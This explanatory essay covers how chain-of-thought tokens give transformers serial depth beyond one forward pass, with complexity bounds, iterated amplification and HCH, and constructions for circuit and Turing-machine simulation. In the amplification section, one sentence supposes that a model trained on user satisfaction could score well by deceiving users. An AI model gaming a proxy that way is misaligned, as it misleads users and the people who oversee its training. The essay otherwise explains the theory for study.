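# Chain-of-thought tokens as a source of serial depth beyond one forward pass

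## Forward passes, serial depth and iterated amplification

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, carries out a fixed number of steps in sequence each time it produces a piece of text, however hard the question. It can take more steps by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and then using that text as further input. The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps it has to take one after another because each needs the result of the last. A chain of thought allows more serial depth than a single run through the network.

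The limit on serial computation in one forward pass also matters for iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge. A model answers a hard question by calling copies of itself several times, and is then trained to produce the same answer directly. The calls may have to happen in sequence, but a direct answer allows few sequential steps. Whether a chain of thought can provide more depends first on what happens inside the network when it produces a single token.

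### How a transformer produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds numbers that encode the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a layer as an operation that takes in and outputs one vector per position, so the number of vectors stays the same from layer to layer.

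Each layer applies attention, which moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. For attention, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every position. It takes the dot product of one position's query with each position's key, converts the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the value vectors. It then applies a linear map to the average and adds the result to the position's existing vector. In models that generate text, a mask restricts attention so that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

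After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. This run from input text to next token is a forward pass. To get a longer text, the software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again. In chain of thought, the model uses the same loop to generate intermediate tokens, called reasoning tokens, before it answers. Each reasoning token becomes part of the input for every later pass.

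In a forward pass, information moves up one layer at a time and either stays at its token position or moves to a later one. For example, the layer-20 vector for the tenth token depends on the layer-19 vectors for tokens one to ten, which depend on layer-18 vectors, and so on. Suppose a 40-layer model has computed a useful intermediate result by layer 30 at the tenth token. Layers 31 to 40 can use that result at the tenth token and all later ones, but layer 5 at the eleventh token cannot. If the rest of the calculation takes more than ten layers, the pass ends before the calculation is finished.

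A model can get past the depth limit of a single forward pass by writing a token. The choice of token depends on the top layer, and the token enters the next pass at the bottom, so a 40-layer model can use all 40 layers again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as a working memory in the sense that it is the only route by which a late layer's result can get back to an early layer, so the longest flows of information have to pass through it. This is true of the standard transformer, but some experimental designs feed the last layer's vector back into the first layer instead of turning it into a token. Such a model can go through its layers many times without writing anything a person could read.

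### Serial depth and size

Suppose there are five cups in a row and a list of eight shuffles, each of which rearranges the cups in a stated way. Each shuffle is one of the 120 permutations of five objects. Doing two shuffles in succession has the same effect as doing some single shuffle, called their composition. The task is to find the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing all eight in order.

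Combining eight permutations into one takes seven compositions, because each composition turns two permutations into one. A person could work from left to right, composing the first two, then composing the result with the third, and so on, but each composition would have to wait for the one before. Composition is associative, so the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same. Four people could therefore compose the first permutation with the second, the third with the fourth, the fifth with the sixth, and the seventh with the eighth, all at once. Two of them could then compose the four results in pairs, and one could compose the last two. This still takes seven compositions (4 + 2 + 1), but they are done in three rounds.

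The size of a computation is its total number of steps. Its serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Composing the eight permutations takes seven steps either way, but the depth is seven when working left to right and three when working in pairs. For a thousand permutations, both procedures take 999 steps, but the depth is 999 when working left to right and ten when working in pairs.

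Pairing works only because composition is associative, and many computations have no similar property. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, give the example of Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. A fixed table with eight entries determines a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finding a cell's state after n updates seems to require computing the rows in between. Liu and colleagues class the problem as inherently serial, on the widely held assumption that some problems with fast sequential solutions have no fast parallel ones. They also note that extra processors help with a pile of easy Sudokus but not with a hard one in which every blank depends on the others, even if the total work is equal.

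Depth is therefore primarily a property of a procedure. The depth of a problem is the depth of the shallowest procedure that solves it, with some limit on the procedure's size. Without one, a table could list the answer for every possible sequence of eight permutations and reduce the depth to a single look-up, though it would need 120^8 entries, or about 4.3 × 10^16. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) rule out such tables by counting only procedures whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters, that is, at most some fixed power of it.

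They apply the measure to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They count elementary operations on at most two numbers, so a sum over T numbers has depth log₂ T, because the numbers can be added in pairs, as with the cups. In the one-billion-parameter version, a forward pass over T tokens has a depth of at most 4,370 + 8 log₂ T. This bound rises by eight each time the text doubles in length, and reaches 4,490 at the model's maximum text length. The 27-billion-parameter version has a bound of 11,662, about 2.6 times as high. These are upper bounds, and a better arrangement of the same calculation could have less depth.

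The serial depth between one written token and the next does not seem to have changed much in newer models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that across open-weight models this depth correlates closely with the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly over recent years. The paper also reports a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the computation graphs of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4's, which dates from 2023. This is the company's own account of unpublished designs, but it agrees with the pattern in the open models.

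### Circuits and complexity classes

Proofs about transformers usually use Boolean circuits. Such a circuit is a loop-free network of gates whose wires each carry a 0 or a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

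A single circuit takes inputs of one fixed length. A problem such as "compose n permutations" therefore needs a family of circuits, one for each length, and circuit complexity measures how fast their size and depth grow with n. A given transformer has the same number of layers whatever the input length, so it resembles a family of constant depth. This depth leaves out the log₂ T term in the Gemma formula because the relevant circuit classes count a gate with any number of inputs as one step.

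Complexity classes group problems by the resources that suffice to solve them. Researchers use a hierarchy of six such classes to describe what transformers can compute. In the table, n is the length of the input, and all circuits have polynomial size.

| Class | Resources allowed | Example | Proved larger than the class above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Add two whole numbers | – |
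| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Multiply two whole numbers | Yes |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; gates with at most two inputs | Compose n permutations of five objects | No, only conjectured |
| L | A sequential computer with working memory proportional to log n | Given one chain of arrows and two points on it, decide which comes first | No, only conjectured |
| NL | The same memory, plus the ability to guess and check | Decide whether any route leads from one point of a network of one-way streets to another | No, only conjectured |
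| P | A sequential computer with polynomial time | Given a circuit and its inputs, find the output | No, only conjectured |

Each class contains all those above it. TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, because no constant-depth, polynomial-size family of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute majority. The other inclusions are believed to be strict, but this has not been proven. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has ruled out even that TC0 equals P, in which case all the classes from the second row down would be the same. Few researchers expect this, but because it remains possible, claims about what a forward pass cannot do tend to be conditional. For example, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason (2026)* assumes the standard conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 and derives from it a limit on transformers that answer without a chain of thought.

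The cups show why the condition takes that form. Seven bits are enough to label any of the 120 permutations of five cups, so composing two permutations is a function of 14 bits, which a small circuit of fixed size can compute. Composing the permutations in pairs with copies of that circuit takes depth proportional to log n, which puts the problem in NC1. Nobody knows how to do it in constant depth. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts (2025)*, the problem is complete for NC1, a result that goes back to Barrington in 1986. Every other problem in NC1 therefore reduces to it, so a constant-depth solution with majority gates would put all of NC1 in TC0. The number of cups matters because the permutations of four or fewer objects form solvable groups, for which TC0 circuits suffice.

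This literature uses "serial" in a loose and a strict sense. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) count permutation composition as inherently serial, since a constant number of layers presumably cannot handle it. Liu and colleagues reserve the term for problems that a circuit could not solve even if its depth grew as a power of log n. By that standard, the cups problem is parallel and only something like Rule 110 is serial. Both kinds of problem eventually need more depth than a fixed number of layers provides, but the depth needed for the cups grows far more slowly if the network has learned to work in pairs.

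### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Training a model requires some way to tell good answers from bad ones. People can label photographs. They cannot label economic policies or plans for securing a large computer network with any confidence, and a convenient stand-in such as user satisfaction invites a model that scores well on it by deceiving the users. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed to build the missing training signal out of easier questions. One round goes as follows:

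1. A person, H, receives a question.
2. H puts a sub-question to a copy of the current model, reads the answer, puts another sub-question, and continues for a fixed number of turns.
3. H combines what came back into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it gives this answer at once when it receives the question.

The first three steps are amplification, since H working with several copies of the model can do more than one copy alone. The fourth is distillation, in which a fast model learns to reproduce the output of a slower system. The next round starts with the improved model. To save people's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate H and use it to produce most of the training examples.

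Suppose H can compose only two permutations at a time. In the first round, the model learns to do the same. In the second, H receives four permutations, sends each pair to a copy of the model and composes the two results, and the model learns to compose four at once. In the third, H splits eight permutations into two groups of four. The full decomposition tree for eight permutations has one question about eight, two about four and four about two. These seven nodes each require one composition and are arranged on three levels, as in the pairing procedure. After the third round, however, the model must compose all eight permutations without calling any copies.

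Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the system of a person and a model M, and describes training as repeatedly trying to make M imitate Amp(M). The process would end at a model that amplification no longer changes. Christiano calls that end point HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It consists of a person who answers questions with the help of copies of that person, who can each consult further copies, and so on without limit. This produces answers only if the sub-questions keep getting easier until somebody can answer without help. Hubinger notes that reaching HCH exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so it serves as a target to approach.

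*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) describes two versions of HCH. In weak HCH, the copies only pass questions down and answers up. In strong HCH, they can also message one another and share an external memory. Most people who say HCH mean the weak version, which is the plain tree, although Christiano had come to use the name for the strong one. Both versions assume that people can break every important question into easier ones. Hubinger suggests that a tree of people might fail to reproduce flashes of insight, for example.

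### The depth that distillation removes

Christiano and colleagues stress that a distilled model has no recursive structure, that training discards the decomposition, and that the model will generally reach its answers by some other procedure. They see this as an advantage because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. They say that at the end of training, a single agent "approximates" an exponentially large team.

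This hope is reasonable for the size of the tree, because a network can do a vast amount of work in parallel in one pass and can store in its weights results that the team had to work out. Depth is harder to match, because each round of amplification can add a level to the computation while the model's number of layers stays fixed. The number of levels may even understate the serial depth, since H can choose the second sub-question based on the first answer, and then the calls within a level must also run one after another. Three levels of permutations fit easily into a network with dozens of layers, but as the questions grow, a fixed network can keep up only where it can find a shallow procedure.

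It is uncertain how often real questions lack a parallel method. Liu and colleagues point out that their classification concerns the worst case, so most instances in practice may allow a parallel method, and an approximate answer may be enough. A distilled model could then be right nearly all the time but fail on the instances whose steps really depend on each other.

The model could keep calling its copies whenever it answers, but the compute would then multiply with each level, which distillation was meant to avoid. One could add layers after every round, but that means building a new, deeper network each time. The remaining option is to let the model write before it answers. With the eight permutations, it could write down the running result after each composition, so that no single pass has to do more than one composition. With a harder question, it could write out sub-questions and answer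 them in turn. Li and colleagues explain the intuition by counting serial steps. Without a chain of thought, the number of steps cannot exceed the network's fixed depth, but with T intermediate tokens it can rise to about T.

The question is whether reasoning tokens in one chain can supply the serial depth that a tree of calls had and a direct answer lacks. The calls also gave H a series of short questions and answers to look at one by one, which a long chain of text from a single model may or may not offer, even if it supplies the depth.

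## What one forward pass cannot compute

A distilled model that answers immediately has only one forward pass for the whole question. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that such a pass can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can solve. They did this by converting the network, part by part, into a circuit of this kind with the same output.

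### From layers to circuits

Circuits work on bits, so the proof first has to fix how many bits each number inside the network has. Early proofs that transformers can carry out any computation relied on unlimited precision, which is unrealistic because it would let a single number store a whole book in its digits. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that with a constant number of bits, an attention head cannot spread its weight evenly over a long input. The usual compromise is to allow on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is enough to write down any position in the input, and so to point from one token to another, but too few to pack the whole input into one vector.

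At each position, an attention head needs only multiplications, sums over the input, a division and the exponential function, which turns every score into a positive number.

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) gives a constant-depth circuit for each of these operations. Multiplication and division of two numbers were already known to be in TC0. The circuit for the exponential computes the first terms of its Taylor series by multiplication, then adds them. The sums over all n positions seem to need more depth, because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log n rounds, as with the cups.

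Majority gates get around this because they can count. Suppose a circuit must count how many of n bits are 1. A majority gate with some constant 0s or 1s added to its inputs can test whether at least k of the bits are 1, for any chosen k. The circuit can run n such gates in parallel, one for each k. If the gate for 37 outputs 1 and the gate for 38 outputs 0, the count is 37, and a few more levels of gates turn this into a binary number. Adding n long numbers also involves carries, but constant depth is still enough.

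One head at one position therefore becomes a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. Heads and positions within a layer don't need each other's outputs, so their circuits can run in parallel, which adds size but no depth. The feed-forward network needs only more sums and products and a comparison with zero. If the circuit for one layer has depth c, the circuit for L layers has depth cL. Neither c nor L depends on the input length n, so a longer input makes the circuit larger but not deeper.

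One simple program must also generate the circuits for all input lengths. Without this condition, called uniformity, the class would include some problems that no computer can solve. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) lists TC0 proofs with increasingly strict versions of the condition.

Chiang shows that the ceiling still holds when the number of bits of precision grows as any fixed power of n. The limit comes from the parallel design that also makes transformers efficient to train at massive scale. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits, although they call this speculative.

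### Constant precision and the AC0 ceiling

Deployed models use numbers of 32 bits or fewer, however long the input is. Li and colleagues therefore assume a constant number of bits. They also round after every addition, whereas most earlier proofs compute the sum exactly and round once at the end. Under these assumptions, a single pass can only solve problems in AC0, the class without majority gates.

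A running total can stop increasing if it is rounded after each addition. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 1 to 1,000 gives 1,001, which rounds back to 1,000. More generally, a total with a constant number of bits has only a constant number of possible values. Rounded addition also preserves order, so if one total is at least as large as another, it remains so after the same number is added to both. But to track whether a count is odd or even, a machine has to swap two states each time it reads a 1, which reverses their order. Li and colleagues prove that AC0 circuits can simulate any machine whose updates preserve order in this way.

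This tighter bound implies limits that do not depend on a conjecture. Complexity theorists have proved that AC0 circuits cannot decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s or compose a list of permutations of five objects. A constant-precision transformer must therefore fail at both tasks once the input is long enough.

The conclusion depends on how the network adds. Li and colleagues assume that it adds terms one at a time in a fixed order, and they leave tree summation, which computes several partial sums in parallel, to future work. If precision grows with log n and the network still rounds after every addition, they recover the TC0 upper bound for fixed-point numbers, but the floating-point case remains open.

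Neither upper bound can be tightened without more restrictions. If the embedding size can grow polynomially with input length, constant-precision transformers can solve every problem in AC0, and log-precision transformers can solve every problem in TC0.

### Problems above the TC0 ceiling

With log precision, each claim that one forward pass cannot solve a problem depends on an unproved separation between complexity classes. Composing permutations is complete for NC1, and the other problems in the table are complete for larger classes.

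| Problem | Complete for | One pass fails on long inputs if |
|---|---|---|
| Compose n permutations of five objects | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Decide whether two points of a network of two-way streets are connected | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| Decide whether a route connects two points of a network of one-way streets | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Find the output of a given circuit on given inputs | P | TC0 ≠ P |

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) attaches such conditions to each of its negative claims. Some conditions are weaker than others. Since each class contains the ones above it, a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would establish all four failures, but a proof that TC0 differs from P would establish only the last, which concerns circuit evaluation. That claim is the safest, because it could be false only if every problem solvable in polynomial time also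 had a constant-depth solution.

A transformer may be able to do only part of what looks like a single task in one forward pass. Chiang gives the example of logical formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). A transformer can check in one pass whether the brackets match, but deciding whether the formula is true is complete for NC1.

### A bound that needs no conjecture

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) showed, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that a single transformer layer cannot compose two functions if their domain is large enough relative to the layer's size. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended this result to any fixed number of layers, for models with the causal mask used in text generation.

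Suppose a prompt lists every city's mayor, then every person's home city, and finally asks for the mayor of Ann's city. The last token can look up Ann's city in one layer and the mayor in the next. The tokens in the list of mayors cannot compute the answer in advance, because they come before the list of home cities and receive no information from it. Chen and colleagues' task chains L such look-ups, with the table for the last one at the start of the prompt. Each look-up after the first also depends on a value that appears only in the final token, which prevents shortcuts.

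Let H be the number of attention heads per layer, d the dimension of each head, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the prompt. The theorem says that an L-layer model cannot do L look-ups whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

provided that L is at most roughly log log n. One more layer makes the task easy. A model with L + 1 layers can do it with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n, whereas with L layers the number has to grow as a power of n itself.

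To prove this, Chen and colleagues imagine a row of people who each hold one part of the prompt and exchange one round of messages per layer. The size of the messages depends on H × d × p. Because of the mask, people near the start of the prompt retain nothing from those further along. Chen and colleagues then show, round by round, that many versions of the early tables lead to the same messages. After L rounds, the last person still cannot tell apart two versions that require different answers.

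This argument depends on the mask. A comparable bound for models without a mask would imply breakthroughs on long-open questions about circuits, and those models need only about log L layers for the task. The theorem therefore shows how slowly information travels through masked layers, but it does not show that a transformer fails at any problem outside TC0. A model with L + 1 layers can solve the task, so the task is in TC0 for any fixed L.

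The exponent in the bound shrinks quickly with depth, from 1/256 for two layers to about 1/(5 × 10^33) for 28. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) applies the bound to Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters and 28 layers. The model has 28 heads of dimension 128 and uses 16-bit numbers, so H × d × p is 57,344. The bound guarantees failure only for prompts of at least about 10^(10^34.4) tokens. For the 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter version, the threshold is about 10^(10^77.8) tokens. For a two-layer model with the same heads as the smaller one, the formula still gives about 10^1,218 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

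These lengths give little indication of when real models start to fail. The theorem guarantees failure beyond them but does not rule out failure at shorter lengths, so a sharper proof might lower the bound considerably. Kurtulush therefore uses the bound only as a motivation for measuring accuracy on ordinary prompts.

### What a few more layers buy

The TC0 ceiling means that, if the relevant conjecture holds, no single network of fixed depth and log precision can solve the problem exactly at every input length. It doesn't specify a length at which a network must start to fail. For any given maximum length, a large enough network can solve the problem, if only by storing a table of all the answers. Every deployed model has a maximum prompt length, so the ceiling alone doesn't rule out any particular answer the model might give. In practice, the important question is how many layers a problem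 needs as its instances get longer.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) answer this for two problems by letting the number of layers grow with log n. Their first result covers regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. The cups are an example, with the 120 possible orders as the states. Each symbol acts as a function from states to states, and these functions can be composed in pairs. The construction takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each doubling of the input therefore adds four layers, and a thousand shuffles would need 45.

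By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers for 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding. In the permutation example of iterated amplification, each round doubles the number of shuffles the model must compose at once, so a 32-layer network is deep enough for six rounds and an 80-layer network for eighteen.

The second result concerns connectivity. The network first records which pairs of points are directly connected. It then finds all pairs connected by a path of at most two steps, then four, then eight, by checking for each pair whether some third point links two shorter paths. This takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers are enough for about 2.1 billion. But the method also needs some attention heads without a mask and n³ blank tokens as working space, or about two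 million tokens for 128 points. No real model could run the procedure on 2.1 billion points, even though 80 layers would be deep enough.

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether it does, using the even permutations of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce), which are as hard to compose as the full set in the relevant sense. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations, labeling every position with the correct running result. For each combination of depth and width, they took the best of several training runs and recorded the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate.

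With width fixed at 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results fit the line d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is the number of permutations. Each doubling of n required about five more layers, close to the four in the construction. According to this fit, 6 layers can handle about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310. The construction would handle only 16 with 24 layers, so the trained models outperformed it at this scale. Increasing the width helped far less. In six-layer models, doubling it from 512 to 1,024 raised the limit from about 23 permutations to about 30. These models were trained only on this task, so a language model with the same number of layers may handle far fewer permutations.

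Extra layers help a lot with both problems because each has a shortcut that doubles the reach at each stage. Circuit evaluation probably has no such shortcut. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even a number of layers that grows as a power of log n would not be enough unless every problem with a fast sequential solution also has a fast parallel one. If a network can only follow the steps in order, twice as many steps take twice as many layers. If each sub-question in an amplification tree depends on the previous answer and takes two or three layers to answer, the tree could then use up 80 layers after at most a few dozen sub-questions.

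## How a written token adds a serial step

A model that runs out of layers partway through a calculation can write down an intermediate result and use the same layers again. Merrill and Sabharwal define this loop in their work on chain of thought. Let f be the function that a transformer computes in one forward pass, which takes a string of tokens and gives the next token. Let f^k(x) be the whole text after k passes on the prompt x. Then

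f^0(x) = x,

f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(x) followed by f(f^k(x)).

Suppose x is a request for the running totals of 3, 4 and 5, and each number is one token. The first pass gives 3, so f^1(x) is the request followed by 3. The second pass takes in this longer text and gives 7, and the third gives 12. Each pass applies the same function f because the weights do not change.

The definition assumes that f always gives the same token for the same text. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that deployed systems often pick at random among the most likely tokens, so one prompt can lead to different chains. The proofs in this area omit that randomness.

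### The longest path through a chain

In one forward pass, a path from the prompt to the next token goes through the network's L layers once. Each token the model writes is fed back into the bottom layer as input, so the path can go through the layers again.

After a model with L layers writes t tokens, the longest path has gone through tL layers, or (t + 1)L counting the pass that gives the answer. A 40-layer model that answers immediately applies 40 layers in sequence. If it first writes 1,000 tokens, it can apply up to 40,040.

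Many chains add far less serial depth than their length allows, because a new token adds depth only if it depends on the tokens before it. A model that lists the capitals of ten countries could have given them in any order, so writing them in sequence adds almost no serial depth. A row of identical dots adds none, since a dot that would have appeared anyway carries no information.

A written token also carries little information back to the bottom of the network. It is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, and a choice from 128,000 options carries at most log₂ 128,000 bits, or about 17. Each vector in Qwen-2.5-7B can hold 57,344 bits, about 3,400 times as many.

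The running result in the cups problem takes seven bits, so it fits in one 17-bit token, but a half-finished Sudoku or a page of algebra does not. Later passes can attend to every earlier token, so t tokens together carry up to 17t bits. The state of a calculation can therefore be spread along the chain, provided that each pass can find the parts it needs. Two constructions show how a transformer can do this.

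### One gate per token

Li and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can evaluate any Boolean circuit if it writes one token for each gate. Every token is a 0 or a 1. The circuit contains only NOT and AND gates, which are enough to build all the others. The inputs and gates have consecutive numbers, and each gate takes its inputs from lower numbers, so the model already has the values it needs when it reaches a gate.

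For example, suppose a burglar alarm has two motion sensors, x1 and x2, and a switch, x3. It should sound if the switch is on and at least one sensor has detected movement. With NOT and AND gates, "at least one" takes four gates: NOT x1, NOT x2, an AND of those two results, and a NOT of that. A fifth gate, an AND, combines the result with x3. The inputs are numbered 1 to 3 and the gates 4 to 8.

At each position, the network needs the type of the next gate and the locations of its inputs. In this construction, both are stored in the position vector, the list of numbers that encodes the token's position. For example, the vector at position 5 contains the position's own number, the type of gate 6, and the numbers of gate 6's inputs, 4 and 5. The vector also has four slots for the current token's value, the two input values and the result. If each position number takes k bits, the vector has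 3k + 6 entries, which is 15 for the alarm.

One pass goes as follows:

1. The attention in the first layer finds the position that holds the gate's first input and copies its value into a slot.
2. The attention in the second layer does the same for the second input.
3. The feed-forward network in the second layer applies the gate, and the model writes the result as the next token.

If the first sensor is quiet, the second has detected movement and the switch is on, the input is 0, 1, 1. The model then writes five tokens:

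| Current position | Next gate | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gate 4: NOT of 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Gate 5: NOT of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Gate 6: AND of 4 and 5 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Gate 7: NOT of 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Gate 8: AND of 7 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The last token is the circuit's output, so the alarm sounds.

A single formula covers both types of gate. Let a and b be the two fetched values, and let c be 0 for a NOT gate and 1 for an AND gate. The feed-forward network computes

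relu(1 − a − c) + relu(a + b + c − 2),

where relu turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. For a NOT gate, the first term is 1 − a and the second is always 0, so it does not matter what the second look-up returned. For an AND gate, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 only if both inputs are 1. At gate 6, where a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the terms are relu(−1) and relu(0), and the result is 0.

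The look-ups have to be exact, although Li and colleagues allow only a constant number of bits per value. In the smallest version, values run from −3.75 to 3.75 in steps of 0.25. The network compares the target number with each position's number, one bit at a time. For each bit, it adds 3.75 to a score if the two agree and subtracts 3.75 if they differ. It then subtracts another 3.75 in either case. As long as all bits agree, the score rises to 3.75 and returns to 0 each time. After one disagreement, it drops to −3.75 and stays there, because no lower value exists. If a later bit agrees, the score rises to 0, but the next subtraction returns it to −3.75.

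Every match therefore scores 0 and every mismatch scores −3.75. Attention then applies the exponential function, which turns the match into 1 and a mismatch into about 0.02, which rounds to 0. This rounding makes the look-up exact, because all the weight falls on the right position. The same crude rounding stops the network from counting in a single pass.

Because each gate's value comes back as a token, two layers are enough for a circuit of any depth. However, the chain needs a token for every gate, including gates that could have worked at the same time. In the alarm circuit, gates 4 and 5 don't need each other's results, so the circuit has a depth of four, but the chain still takes five tokens. In larger circuits the gap between depth and chain length can be much larger, because the chain's length depends on the number of gates.

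### One Turing-machine step per token

The weights in the first construction implement only a general rule for fetching two values and applying a gate. The circuit is in the position vectors, so every problem and every input length needs its own set of vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this by simulating a Turing machine, putting in the weights a single program that handles inputs of every length.

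A Turing machine has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that is on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, a table maps the current state and the symbol under the head to a new state, a symbol to write and a direction for the head to move.

The machine in the next table counts in binary. It first writes # in cell 0 to mark the end of the tape. Cell 1 holds the lowest digit, cell 2 the next, and so on. In the "carry" state, the machine adds one to the number by moving right and turning 1s into 0s until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it turns into a 1. In the "return" state, it goes back to the # and starts again.

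| Step | Cell under the head | State | Symbol there | Token written: new state, symbol, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | start | blank | carry, #, +1 |
| 2 | 1 | carry | blank | return, 1, −1 |
| 3 | 0 | return | # | carry, #, +1 |
| 4 | 1 | carry | 1 | carry, 0, +1 |
| 5 | 2 | carry | blank | return, 1, −1 |
| 6 | 1 | return | 0 | return, 0, −1 |

After step 2 the tape holds the number one, and after step 5 it holds the number two, with a 0 in cell 1 and a 1 in cell 2.

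The tape can grow too long to fit into one token, so each token records only a change: the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the move it makes. With three states, three symbols to write and two moves, the counter needs at most 18 different tokens, so each token carries fewer than five bits.

To write the sixth token, the network needs the current state and the symbol under the machine's head. The state is in the fifth token. The symbol is harder to find, because no token contains the head's position or the full tape. The network has to reconstruct both from the list of changes.

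The head started at cell 0, so its position is the sum of the moves so far: 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Attention can only compute weighted averages. If it spreads its weight evenly over the five tokens, it gives 1/5. A second average over the same tokens, which counts the first token as 1 and the others as 0, gives 1/5 as well and so records how many tokens there are. (In the full construction, the averages also run over the prompt, which changes the denominators but not the method.)

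The network must now find earlier steps at which the head was on the same cell. The head was there at steps 2 and 4, but the average of the moves was 1 at step 2 and 1/3 at step 4. The network has to recognise that all three fractions stand for the same cell.

### The layer-norm hash

Merrill and Sabharwal do this with layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers that keeps vectors at a uniform scale. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and then divides the vector by its length. They define the layer-norm hash of two numbers as

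φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y).

The four entries add up to zero, so the subtraction changes nothing, and only the division by the length, √(2x² + 2y²), remains. If x and y both shrink by some factor, the length shrinks by the same factor and the result is unchanged. For a head at cell h and an average over i tokens, this means that

φ(h/i, 1/i) = φ(h, 1) = (h, 1, −h, −1) / √(2h² + 2).

At steps 2, 4 and 6, the network computes φ(1, 1), φ(1/3, 1/3) and φ(1/5, 1/5). All three equal (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2), so the number of tokens no longer affects the result.

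Attention compares vectors by their dot product. For two cells q and k, the dot product of the hashes is

φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

The score can equal 1 only if the square of its numerator equals the square of its denominator, so that (qk + 1)² = (q² + 1)(k² + 1). Expanding and cancelling common terms leaves 2qk = q² + k², or (q − k)² = 0. The score is therefore 1 if q = k and lower otherwise. Geometrically, it is the cosine of the angle between the arrows from the origin to (q, 1) and (k, 1), which point the same way only if the two points coincide.

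At step 6 the head is on cell 1. The score is 1 for steps 2 and 4, when the head was also on cell 1. It is about 0.95 for step 5, when the head was on cell 2, and about 0.71 for steps 1 and 3, when it was on cell 0. Steps 2 and 4 tie, but the machine wrote a 1 at step 2 and replaced it with a 0 at step 4, so cell 1 now holds the 0.

Merrill and Sabharwal break such ties by subtracting a small penalty from each score, with a larger penalty for older tokens. The penalty must be small enough that an older visit to the right cell still outscores a recent visit to a neighbouring one. They prove that the score between cells i and i − 1 is at most 1 − 1/(2i⁴), and they construct a penalty at position i that stays below 1/(2i⁴). The penalty combines 1/i, 1/(i − 1), 1/(i − 2) and 1/(i − 3), which a single attention layer can compute. With the penalty, step 4 has the highest score and the network retrieves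 the 0.

Attention returns a value even if the head has never visited the cell, as at step 5, so the network also retrieves the hash of the best match and compares it with its own. If the two differ, the cell is blank. The feed-forward network then applies the machine's table to the state and symbol to get the next token. For machines with several tapes, the network repeats the search for each tape, and it reads the input by comparing the head's position with the positions of the prompt's tokens.

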